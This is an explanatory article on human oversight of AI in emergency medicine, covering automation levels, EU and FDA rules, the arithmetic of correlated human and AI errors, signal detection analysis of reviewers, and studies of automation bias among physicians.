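# Human oversight of AI in emergency care, and the evidence on human-machine teaming

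## What it means to keep a human in the loop in emergency care

A 71-year-old man in intensive care has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and his blood pressure is falling. An AI system analyses his monitor readings and laboratory results and proposes a higher dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The proposed dose appears on a bedside screen for a doctor to accept, change or refuse, and the pump stays at its current rate unless the doctor approves a new one.

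An AI system has a human in the loop when its output takes effect only after a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Hospitals, ambulance services and regulators rely on this check to catch mistakes by AI systems that advise on urgent care. Whether it protects patients depends on how often a doctor would stop a dangerous dose recommended by the AI, and how often she would stop a good one. Those rates are much harder to establish than whether a doctor is at the bedside, and knowing the AI's accuracy is not enough to determine them.

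With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An infusion pump, for example, would change its own rate while a doctor followed the monitor, ready to override it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the arrangement to the risk, with a human in the loop where a bad output could do serious damage and a human on the loop where the risk is low. They acknowledge that review takes time and may delay an urgent decision. Their scheme fits emergency medicine badly because emergency patients are usually in serious danger, which is a reason for a human check, but also need urgent treatment, which is a reason against one. An implanted defibrillator, for instance, gives its shock without anyone's approval, despite the extreme danger, because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping cannot wait.

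Most clinical AI is decision support, software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. This design puts a human in the loop, but when a warning system misses a patient, it produces no output for the clinician to reject. Human-machine teaming is the broader term for people and an AI system sharing a task. Researchers study the team as one unit and measure its joint result, such as whether a patient gets the right dose, regardless of whether a person or the AI made a mistake along the way.

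### Stages and levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages and pointed out that a designer can automate each to a different degree. Most systems need a description this detailed, and "the AI advises and the doctor decides" is too coarse for them.

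| Stage | What the machine takes over | Example in emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and recording | Software transcribes an emergency call |
| Information analysis | Interpreting and predicting | Software estimates the probability of bleeding on a head scan |
| Decision selection | Choosing among actions | Software proposes a dose of noradrenaline |
| Action implementation | Carrying the action out | A pump changes its own infusion rate |

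They used a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level 1 the person does everything. The machine lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

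The sepsis system works at level 4 if the doctor has to type the new rate into the pump herself, and at level 5 if one tap on "accept" reprograms the pump. The boundary between in the loop and on the loop runs between levels 5 and 6, which can look almost the same on a screen. If the doctor is called to another bed before responding, the pump keeps running the old dose at level 5 but switches to the new one at level 6.

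The sepsis system is highly automated at the first two stages, where it gathers and interprets the readings without anyone's approval, but has a low level of automation at the last stage. A doctor who checks only the proposed dose therefore accepts the readings and the system's interpretation of them without checking either.

### From the emergency call to discharge

The same man's illness began at home, where his daughter found him feverish and confused after a fall and rang the emergency number. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States about the route from that call to the hospital. They describe the use of AI along it as still limited. Speech recognition can transcribe the caller, and tools built on large language models can help classify and prioritise the call. The dispatcher checks the result while talking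 to the daughter, without being able to see the patient.

In the ambulance, predictive models can interpret the heart tracing and the trend in vital signs, and a paramedic can ask questions of a chatbot that draws on the clinical literature. The paramedic checks what these tools produce, with a physician available by radio. American crews are not physicians and work from written protocols, so a recommendation that departs from the protocol puts them in an awkward position whether or not they follow it.

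At the hospital, a nurse triages patients, sorting them by urgency. Software can propose a category based on the man's age, complaint and vital signs, and the nurse confirms or changes it. A category that is too low leaves him in the waiting room with sepsis, while one that is too high gives him a bed that another patient needs.

A man who has fallen and is confused goes for a head scan. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use such a scan as a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The software highlights suspect regions and scores the probability of a haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the images and makes the decision. They note that human involvement could be minimal if the software sorts the scans fully automatically. A radiologist still reads every scan, but nobody approves the reading order, which may matter most for a patient with a bleed.

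If a patient's circulation collapses in the resuscitation room, much of the equipment used is an older kind of automation. Hou and colleagues reserve the word "automation" for systems that run a fixed procedure with no learned component, such as a device that performs chest compressions. A defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm and advises a shock, and on most public models a rescuer presses the button to deliver it. The resuscitation team leader has seconds to weigh such advice while several people talk at once.

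In intensive care, prediction software monitors patients for deterioration around the clock, and nurses and doctors decide how to respond to its alarms. Systems that propose doses, like the one at this man's bedside, remain mostly research tools. Some ventilators adjust their own settings, which puts the staff on the loop. When he goes home, a language model may draft the discharge summary for a doctor to correct and sign. The work is less urgent by then, but a summary that omits an antibiotic will reach his family doctor after the hospital team has moved on to other patients.

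At nearly all of these points, the person who checks the AI is the clinician already doing the job. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill together. But the roles can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct an unfair ranking. Similarly, an emergency doctor with six patients waiting wants to get a drug running, but overseeing the AI requires her to stop and question whether the drug is right.

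### The case for a human check

The simplest argument for keeping a human in the loop is that AI systems make errors and a second look will catch some of them, though how many depends on whether doctor and AI tend to go wrong on the same patients. Another is the hope, recorded by Sterz and colleagues, that people are better at judging individual or unusual cases, which medicine has plenty of. For example, a patient who has taken steroids for years may have low blood pressure because his adrenal glands no longer respond to illness, and he may need hydrocortisone more than extra noradrenaline. A model's training data may include thousands of ordinary sepsis patients but very few like him.

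Clinicians also know things that never enter the data. The sensor that measures the man's blood pressure through a line in his artery has to be level with his heart. If a nurse lowers the bed and the sensor stays up on its pole, the monitor shows a pressure below the true one, and the AI proposes more of the drug even though his pressure is adequate. The software can't detect this from the reading alone, but someone in the room can easily see that the sensor is too high. The patient's wishes, which he may have told only to his daughter, are often missing from the record too.

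The remaining argument is that somebody should answer for the result. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it and understood enough of what she was doing. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested how this feels to people supervising a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The study measured feelings in a drone task, not in a hospital, but it suggests that a doctor who can do little except click "accept" is poorly placed to bear responsibility. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat the warning that clinicians can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system. Legal liability follows separate rules.

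Sterz and colleagues, following earlier critics, note the irony that developers often build an AI system to do better than human experts, and organisations then appoint those same experts to correct it. Medical diagnosis is one of their examples. This problem most weakens the argument from accuracy, because a doctor who is worse than the software at working out a dose may well replace good doses with bad ones. It weakens the argument from missing information much less, because a doctor who is poor at arithmetic can still notice a sensor on a pole.

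### What European and American rules ask of the overseer

The central European Union text on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its duties fall more on the provider, the company that supplies the system, than on the doctor. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself.

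That last requirement is weak, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still have it. The article also does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The Annex III list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or set their priority, and triage emergency patients. Software that reads scans normally falls under the Annex I rules, which cover products that need a third-party assessment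 under existing EU law, according to the Commission's draft guidelines. So Article 14 could apply to the tool that triaged this man at the hospital door eight months before it applies to the tool that read his scan. Some triage software is also a medical device, and its date may depend on how regulators classify it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches human oversight differently, through an exemption from medical device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software must meet four criteria to qualify. Under the fourth, as described in Cooley's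 *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and must not rely primarily on the recommendation. To that end, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

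Whether software counts as a regulated device depends partly on how quickly the clinician must act. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated support for time-critical decisions as a failure of the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of the advice. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. It has still not defined "time critical", but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes one of its examples of software that remains a regulated device, a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. Given that example, it would be very hard to argue that software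 advising on a noradrenaline dose, needed within minutes, is not a device. Software that reads scans is a device however urgent the decision, because the statutory exemption does not cover the analysis of medical images.

The FDA's guidance puts no duty on the doctor, but unlike Article 14, it acknowledges that a clinician who is present, qualified and willing can still have too little time to check anything.

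### What makes oversight good

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. The first is causal power, which means that she can make a real difference to what happens. A "refuse" button that has no effect on the pump would be what they call a pseudo-option. The second is epistemic access, which means that she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. The third is self-control, the ability to settle on a course of action and follow it through, which severe lack of sleep can take away. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk. If the hospital demands a written report after every override, a tired doctor who doubts a dose but could not easily explain why may let it pass.

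On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Time pressure particularly undermines causal power and epistemic access. An overseer with only a few seconds to act may not have time to understand a warning or, in the extreme case, to press the button.

These conditions can be used to work out why a check failed, but not how often it fails. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" open because different settings need different amounts of each, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

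Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect and override its individual errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. All three require the overseer to monitor and to intervene. They compare monitoring to a signal detection task, in which a person searches for signs of trouble among many cues. The overseer can err either by missing a problem, such as a bad dose, or by seeing a fault where there is none.

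They also argue that one person at the bedside cannot provide all the oversight. They want to supplement this real-time layer with a systemic layer, in which developers or safety officers monitor the system's behaviour over many cases, and a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. In the head-scan example, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. A single doctor may never notice the pattern in a fault that affects one patient in 500, but an officer with all the records could. That would be too late for the first patients affected, and in an emergency only the real-time layer can help them.

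Harm is hard to measure at the bedside because some patients with sepsis die on the right dose and others survive the wrong one. It is more practical to define the quality of oversight by what the overseer does: how often she stops wrong outputs, how often she stops right ones, whether her replacement is better, and how long this takes. All four measures are necessary. A doctor who refuses every proposal stops every dangerous dose but makes the system useless. One who catches an overdose but orders far too little instead still endangers the patient. Even a correct replacement can do harm if it arrives after twenty minutes of dangerously low blood pressure, when a slightly wrong dose at the start would have kept blood flowing to the patient's kidneys.

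## How a second check raises reliability, and when it does not

Safety engineers assume that every safeguard will sometimes fail, so they use several. In the psychologist James Reason's model, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it, a series of barriers stands between a hazard and the patient. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and the patient comes to harm when all the holes line up. Some weaknesses, called "latent conditions", exist long before any accident. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, explain that an organisation can find and fix these in advance, but cannot predict the slips of people at the front line. For example, a doctor might misread a dose because the screen omits the units. The screen's design is a latent condition, and the misreading is a slip.

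In Reason's model, a doctor who checks an AI's advice adds a slice, and so does an AI that checks a doctor. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the model to argue that even a fairly inaccurate AI can be worth adding. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models spot dangers in scientific laboratories. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this threshold treats the AI as if it worked alone. People also miss hazards, because they tire, focus so hard on one thing that they overlook another, and get used to small breaches of the rules. A language model doesn't tire, so it may catch what they miss.

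Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the AI also misses 30% of the hazards the person misses, so 6% of all hazards get past both. Adding the AI raises the share found from 80% to 94%, a gain of 14 percentage points. For someone on a night shift who finds only half the hazards, the same AI raises the share to 85%, a gain of 35 points. Radpour chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and they do not describe any real team.

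### When both miss the same hazards

Misses are independent if the AI is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the person missed it. Independence is a strong assumption. A faint fracture is hard for anyone to see, a badly placed pressure sensor gives the doctor and the software the same wrong reading, and a doctor who trusts the AI may stop looking.

A correlation, r, measures how far the misses coincide. Let p be the share of hazards that the person misses and q the share that the AI misses. By chance alone, both would miss a share pq. The correlation is the difference between the actual share and pq, divided by the standard deviations of the two kinds of miss, which are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging this gives:

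share missed by both = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

With p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and r = 0.3, the square root is about 0.183, and the share of cases that both miss rises from 6% to about 11.5%. The table applies the same correlation to all three of Radpour's examples.

| Person misses | AI misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 11.5% |
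| 50% | 30% | 15% | 21.9% |

In the middle row, the AI catches 70% of the person's misses if the errors are independent but only about 43% if they are correlated. With these miss rates, the correlation cannot go above about 0.76, where the AI misses everything the person misses and adding it does not raise reliability.

Correlation between a person's misses and an AI's can matter more than the AI's accuracy. If the person and the AI each miss 20% of hazards, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of hazards get past both. If the AI instead misses 40%, but independently of the person, only 8% do. A hospital that compared the two AIs by accuracy alone would buy the one that lets more hazards through.

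Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind and gives uncritical deference to the AI as an example. But none of the paper's calculations includes a correlation. Radpour asserts that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI acts as an adviser or auditor, but gives no measurements to support this.

The 6% also depends on the person acting on every correct warning. If she acts on only half, the pair misses 13%, even if their errors are independent. A second check also increases false alarms. If the person raises a false alarm in 10% of safe situations and the AI independently does so in 20%, at least one of them does so in 28%. Radpour regards false alarms as "operational friction" and missed hazards as catastrophes, which may be fair for an explosion in a laboratory. But in a crowded emergency department, a false alarm can take a scanner or a resuscitation bed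 away from someone who needs it.

### What the clinical figures rest on

Radpour supports the argument with two results from medicine. The first is that diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians used AI decision support. Radpour attributes this to prospective cohort studies and cites a 2025 article by Liu and colleagues, but does not give the number of patients, the setting or the definition of an error. Cohort studies do not assign patients to groups at random, so differences between the patients or staff could explain part of the fall.

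Even if the AI caused the entire fall in missed diagnoses, that would not show that its errors were independent of the clinicians' errors. Suppose the AI missed 30% of the diagnoses. If the errors were independent and clinicians acted on every correct suggestion, the miss rate would have fallen to 6.6%. A rate of 12% would imply that the errors had a correlation of about 0.28, or that clinicians ignored some correct suggestions.

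The second result Radpour cites is a 37% reduction in misdiagnoses in emergency medicine, attributed to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, by Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024). That paper is a review with no new data, and the 37% figure does not appear in it. Taylor and colleagues mostly discuss what AI could do. They write that few AI tools have achieved both wide use and consistent clinical impact, and they list measuring AI's effect on diagnostic accuracy as future work. The figure should not be treated as evidence unless someone finds its source.

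*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* compared emergency department examinations with and without AI support, mostly by switching the software on and off on alternate days. Physicians' readings needed revision the next day in 35 of 405 examinations without AI (8.6%) and in 15 of 262 with it (5.7%). That is about a third fewer, close to Radpour's 37%, but the confidence interval runs from 63% fewer revisions to 19% more. A team led by Bern's department of emergency medicine tested diagnostic software on a wider range of complaints and concluded that it could not prevent misdiagnoses (University of Bern, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*).

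The largest test of the arrangement Radpour has in mind, in which an AI audits a person's work, has been in primary care in Kenya. AI Consult, a tool based on a large language model, runs in the background and alerts clinicians only when it detects a possible error in their notes or decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by a team from the clinic network Penda Health, Nairobi County and the AI company OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later trial, which the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre helped to run, randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and included more than 9,600 patients. According to ReachMD, a medical news and education service, the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

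So an AI safety net can reduce errors in ordinary practice. But if the AI had caught 70% of errors independently and clinicians had always acted on its warnings, errors would have fallen by 70%, more than four times the reduction in diagnostic errors in Nairobi. The data do not show how much of the shortfall arose because the AI missed more errors than this assumes, because it made the same errors as clinicians, or because clinicians ignored its warnings.

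### Searching together and reviewing

Radpour's calculation fits work in which a person and a machine both search for hazards and either can report one. Breast screening in England was organised this way before AI, with two people reading each mammogram. According to *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012), the woman received a negative result if neither reader found an abnormality, and a third reader often decided if the two disagreed. The CADET II trial tested whether one reader with detection software could match two readers. It included 31,057 mammograms from three centres and found that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two.

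The third reader is there to screen out false alarms, but can also dismiss a real cancer that only one of the first two readers saw. The pair can therefore miss a larger share of cancers than the formula gives.

In a joint search, the second searcher only adds findings, but a doctor who has to accept or refuse an AI's proposed dose of noradrenaline starts from that proposal, and her decision replaces it. She can therefore replace a right dose with a wrong one. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases in this way.

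A radiologist who reads a head scan before seeing the software's marks is searching, while one who opens the marked scan and decides whether to agree is reviewing. The same software is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors reach the patient in different ways.

A second check can correct errors or introduce new ones, so a study of review has to count the two separately. *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* did this for 26 testers who each diagnosed eight cases, first alone and then with diagnostic software. They made 58 errors alone. With the software they fixed 33 of these and added 7 new ones, which left 32. Two testers, both senior paediatricians, ended up with more errors than they started with. In this study the software prompted people to change their own answers, whereas at the bedside the doctor changes what the AI proposes,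 but the net benefit is still the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced.

### When review helps

Four quantities determine whether review makes the AI's recommendations better or worse overall:

- u, the share of recommendations that are unsafe
- h, the share of unsafe recommendations that the doctor stops
- f, the share of safe recommendations that she stops
- w, the share of those stopped safe recommendations that she replaces with something worse

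We assume for now that she corrects every unsafe recommendation she stops. Review then prevents errors in a share uh of all recommendations and creates them in a share (1−u)fw. Review helps if uh > (1−u)fw, or equivalently if w < uh/((1−u)f).

In a simulated intensive care ward, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) found that doctors would stop 83% of unsafe drug recommendations and 29% of safe ones (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). If doctors with these rates review 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are unsafe, they stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and let 8 or 9 through. They also stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Only about 42 of their 317 stops, or 13%, are therefore justified.

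Whether review helps now depends on the share w. It helps a lot if the doctors replace most of the 275 safe doses with equally good ones, but if they make more than about 15% of those doses worse, they create more errors than they prevent.

| Unsafe share | Unsafe stopped, per 1,000 | Unsafe let through, per 1,000 | Safe stopped, per 1,000 | Share of stops that are justified | Review helps if w is below |
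|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 276.7 | 56.7 | 193.3 | 59% | no limit |
| 5% | 41.5 | 8.5 | 275.5 | 13% | 15% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 287.1 | 3% | 3% |

The top row uses the proportion from the experiment, in which 76 of 228 recommendations were unsafe. At that rate, review would help even if the doctors worsened every safe dose they stopped. If 1% were unsafe, review by equally skilled doctors would help only if they worsened less than about 3% of the safe doses they stopped. A better AI therefore makes it harder for a reviewer to be useful, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations that the reviewer could make worse.

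These figures apply the experiment's stop rates to conditions that the experiment did not test. A doctor who sees one unsafe dose in 100 recommendations may react differently from one who sees one in three. Festor and colleagues also defined unsafe recommendations as extreme overdoses or underdoses, and acknowledge that this could make the stop rate look too high. If real errors are rarer and subtler, 83% is probably too high.

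The assumption that doctors correct every unsafe dose they stop is also generous. If they correct only half, the limit when 5% of doses are unsafe falls from about 15% to 7.5%. Accounting for the severity of errors can raise the limit. The calculation counts a prevented overdose and a slightly worse dose as one error each, although the overdose might kill the patient. If preventing one unsafe dose is worth as much as avoiding five of the errors that review creates, the limit when 1% of doses are unsafe rises to about 14%. The calculation also leaves out delay. About 275 patients wait longer for a safe dose, even if the replacement is just as good.

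Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, report a case in which review clearly helped. They gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions about sepsis treatment, with imperfect advice from an AI. The physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. They therefore corrected poor recommendations in at least 24.5% of decisions, and in more if they also overrode some good ones.

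Under the condition above, there should be a benefit here, because the AI's advice was suboptimal in about two thirds of the decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues had earlier run the same AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. If physicians revised the AI's advice as freely in routine cases, they could lose some of its advantage there. Pooled results from many experiments also fit this pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

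### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A doctor who stops 29% of safe recommendations may struggle to tell good doses from bad ones, or she may tell them apart quite well but object at the slightest doubt. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

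The theory assumes that each recommendation makes the doctor suspicious to some degree. Unsafe doses cause more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap because some safe doses look odd and some unsafe ones look normal. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. The hit rate is the share of unsafe recommendations she stops (here 83%), and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe ones she stops (here 29%).

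Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for unsafe and for safe recommendations, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 if a doctor stops safe and unsafe doses equally often. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, we can calculate sensitivity from the two rates. The threshold must be 0.55 standard deviations above the safe average, because 29% of safe doses exceed it, and 0.95 below the unsafe average, because 83% of unsafe doses do. Sensitivity is the sum of these distances, about 1.5. This figure pools 38 doctors, and pooling people with different thresholds can make their sensitivity look lower than it is.

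Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With sensitivity fixed at 1.5, doctors who wanted to stop 95% of unsafe doses would also stop about 55% of safe ones. If they stopped only 10% of safe doses, they would stop only about 59% of unsafe ones. To stop 95% of unsafe doses and only 10% of safe ones, they would need a sensitivity of about 2.9, nearly twice what they have.

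A hospital can therefore change how often its doctors stop doses without making them any better at spotting bad ones. Requiring a written report after every override raises their threshold for stopping a dose, so they make fewer needless stops but also fewer useful ones. Showing them a blood pressure reading they would otherwise have missed may raise their sensitivity, which can both reduce needless stops and increase useful ones.

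The best threshold depends on how common unsafe recommendations are and how much harm each kind of error does. A safe dose is about 1.35 times as likely as an unsafe one to make one of these doctors only just suspicious enough to object. If 5% of recommendations are unsafe, there are 19 safe ones for every unsafe one, so about 26 of these borderline objections are needless for each one that is justified. That may be acceptable if an objection takes a minute and the unsafe dose would kill. If 1% of recommendations are unsafe, the ratio is about 134 to one, and the doctor would need a higher threshold unless a needless objection does almost no harm. She cannot tell from the patient in front of her how often the AI is wrong, so somebody has to measure that and tell her.

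## Why people let AI errors through

Suppose the AI proposes too much noradrenaline for the man with sepsis because his pressure sensor is too high on its pole. The dose will go through unless the doctor notices that something is wrong, trusts her own judgement over the AI's, and presses "refuse", even if refusing takes extra time or exposes her to blame.

Automation bias mainly affects noticing and weighing. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it as using automation "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing" (quoted in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). A doctor who takes this shortcut may accept a bad dose recommendation or, when no alarm sounds, miss that a patient is getting worse.

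### Noticing that something is wrong

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony of relying on people to correct a system built to outdo them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her argument to current AI in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They argue that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and their grasp of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are most needed.

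Bainbridge also pointed out that people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. This decline may well affect a nurse who watches a bank of monitors through the night, but an emergency doctor seldom looks at any one thing for half an hour.

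Her problem is more likely to be complacency. People check a system less when it has worked well and other tasks compete for their attention. This is partly sensible, since rechecking a dose that has been right forty times takes time away from another patient. But it means people check least where they trust the system most. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents. They get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

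Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when an AI's performance declines. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but scripted its advice to get worse over four blocks of ten recordings.

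| Block | AI correct | Participants correct, with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' 58% accuracy means they caught 58% of its errors and let 42% through. In the first block, they also made the opposite mistake of overruling correct outputs. The AI was right nine times in ten, but participants were right only 81.5% of the time, so they must have overruled between about 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how often they caught its errors.

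Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said the system had changed. Physicians can apparently disagree with one output after another without concluding that the system is broken, so they keep consulting it.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice. This should have kept them looking at the evidence, and the researchers expected it to help. It made no difference overall, and in the last block the participants who judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that difference could easily disappear in a repeat trial, but the results do not support the idea that judging first protects against a failing AI.

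Participants also saw a picture of each heart sound, and in the last block the picture came from a different recording. The researchers meant the mismatch as an extra clue that the system had failed, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of the wrong advice. The judge-first group saw the same mismatched pictures, yet their unaided answers were no worse than in earlier blocks, which suggests that the wrong advice caused most of the drop in accuracy.

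It is unclear whether physicians would do better or worse at work. The participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, which nobody in a resuscitation room can do, but they had no patient to examine and no vital signs. A real fault might also be subtler than a drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and rare errors are even harder to detect.

Errors in fluent text may be especially hard to notice. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for fabricated statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They found 15.8% of the fabrications, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Newer models may fabricate less, but that does not make the remaining fabrications easier to notice.

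### Weighing the AI against one's own view

Falling confidence may explain why the judge-first group in the heart-sound trial gave way to the AI. Inattention can't, because they had already examined the evidence and committed to an answer. Across the four blocks, their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. A physician whom the AI keeps contradicting can doubt either the AI or herself. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made self-doubt the more natural response.

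Telling doctors how accurate an AI is can therefore backfire if the figure is out of date. The 96% figure was realistic and came from published work on AI that analyses heart sounds. A hospital might well print a similar figure in a training leaflet, which would keep reassuring doctors after the system had become less accurate.

The order of events may matter more in other tasks. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work in which physicians became more likely to defer to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Psychologists call this pull of a first answer on later judgements anchoring. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because a prose explanation gives a physician more to be persuaded by than the single word "abnormal".

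#### When the evidence contradicts the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors correct their view of an AI after seeing what happens to patients it has assessed. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and found out at once whether the patient recovered.

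The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery rates. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: drug works equally well for all | Experiment 2: drug works for nobody |
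|---|---|---|
| Gave drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave drug to "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effect in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effect in "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' prescribing helps explain why they missed the errors in the AI's labels. At the average rates in the first experiment, a physician would have treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others, and would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. This difference arose because the physician had acted on the labels, but it made the AI seem right. Comparing only the treated patients would have exposed the error, since 70% of them recovered in both groups.

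In the second experiment, physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it more highly. Most patients were going to recover anyway, so physicians who prescribed the drug often saw many recoveries that it seemed to have caused. To recognize that the drug didn't work, a physician needed to leave enough patients untreated for comparison, and the AI's label discouraged that for half of them.

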